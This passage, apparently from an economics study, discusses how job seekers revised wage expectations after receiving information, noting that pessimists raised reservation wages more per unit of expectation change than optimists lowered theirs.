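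On this evidence, most people did not resist the information unreasonably. But the 2.9 percent figure covers only people who found jobs, and some of them may have earned more because their optimism made them hold out for better pay. If they had not held out, their forecasts would have been further off, and the right correction would have been larger.

How people used their new forecasts is a clearer sign of reluctance. Pessimists raised their reservation wage by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent they raised their expected wage, while optimists lowered theirs by only about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent they lowered their expected wage.
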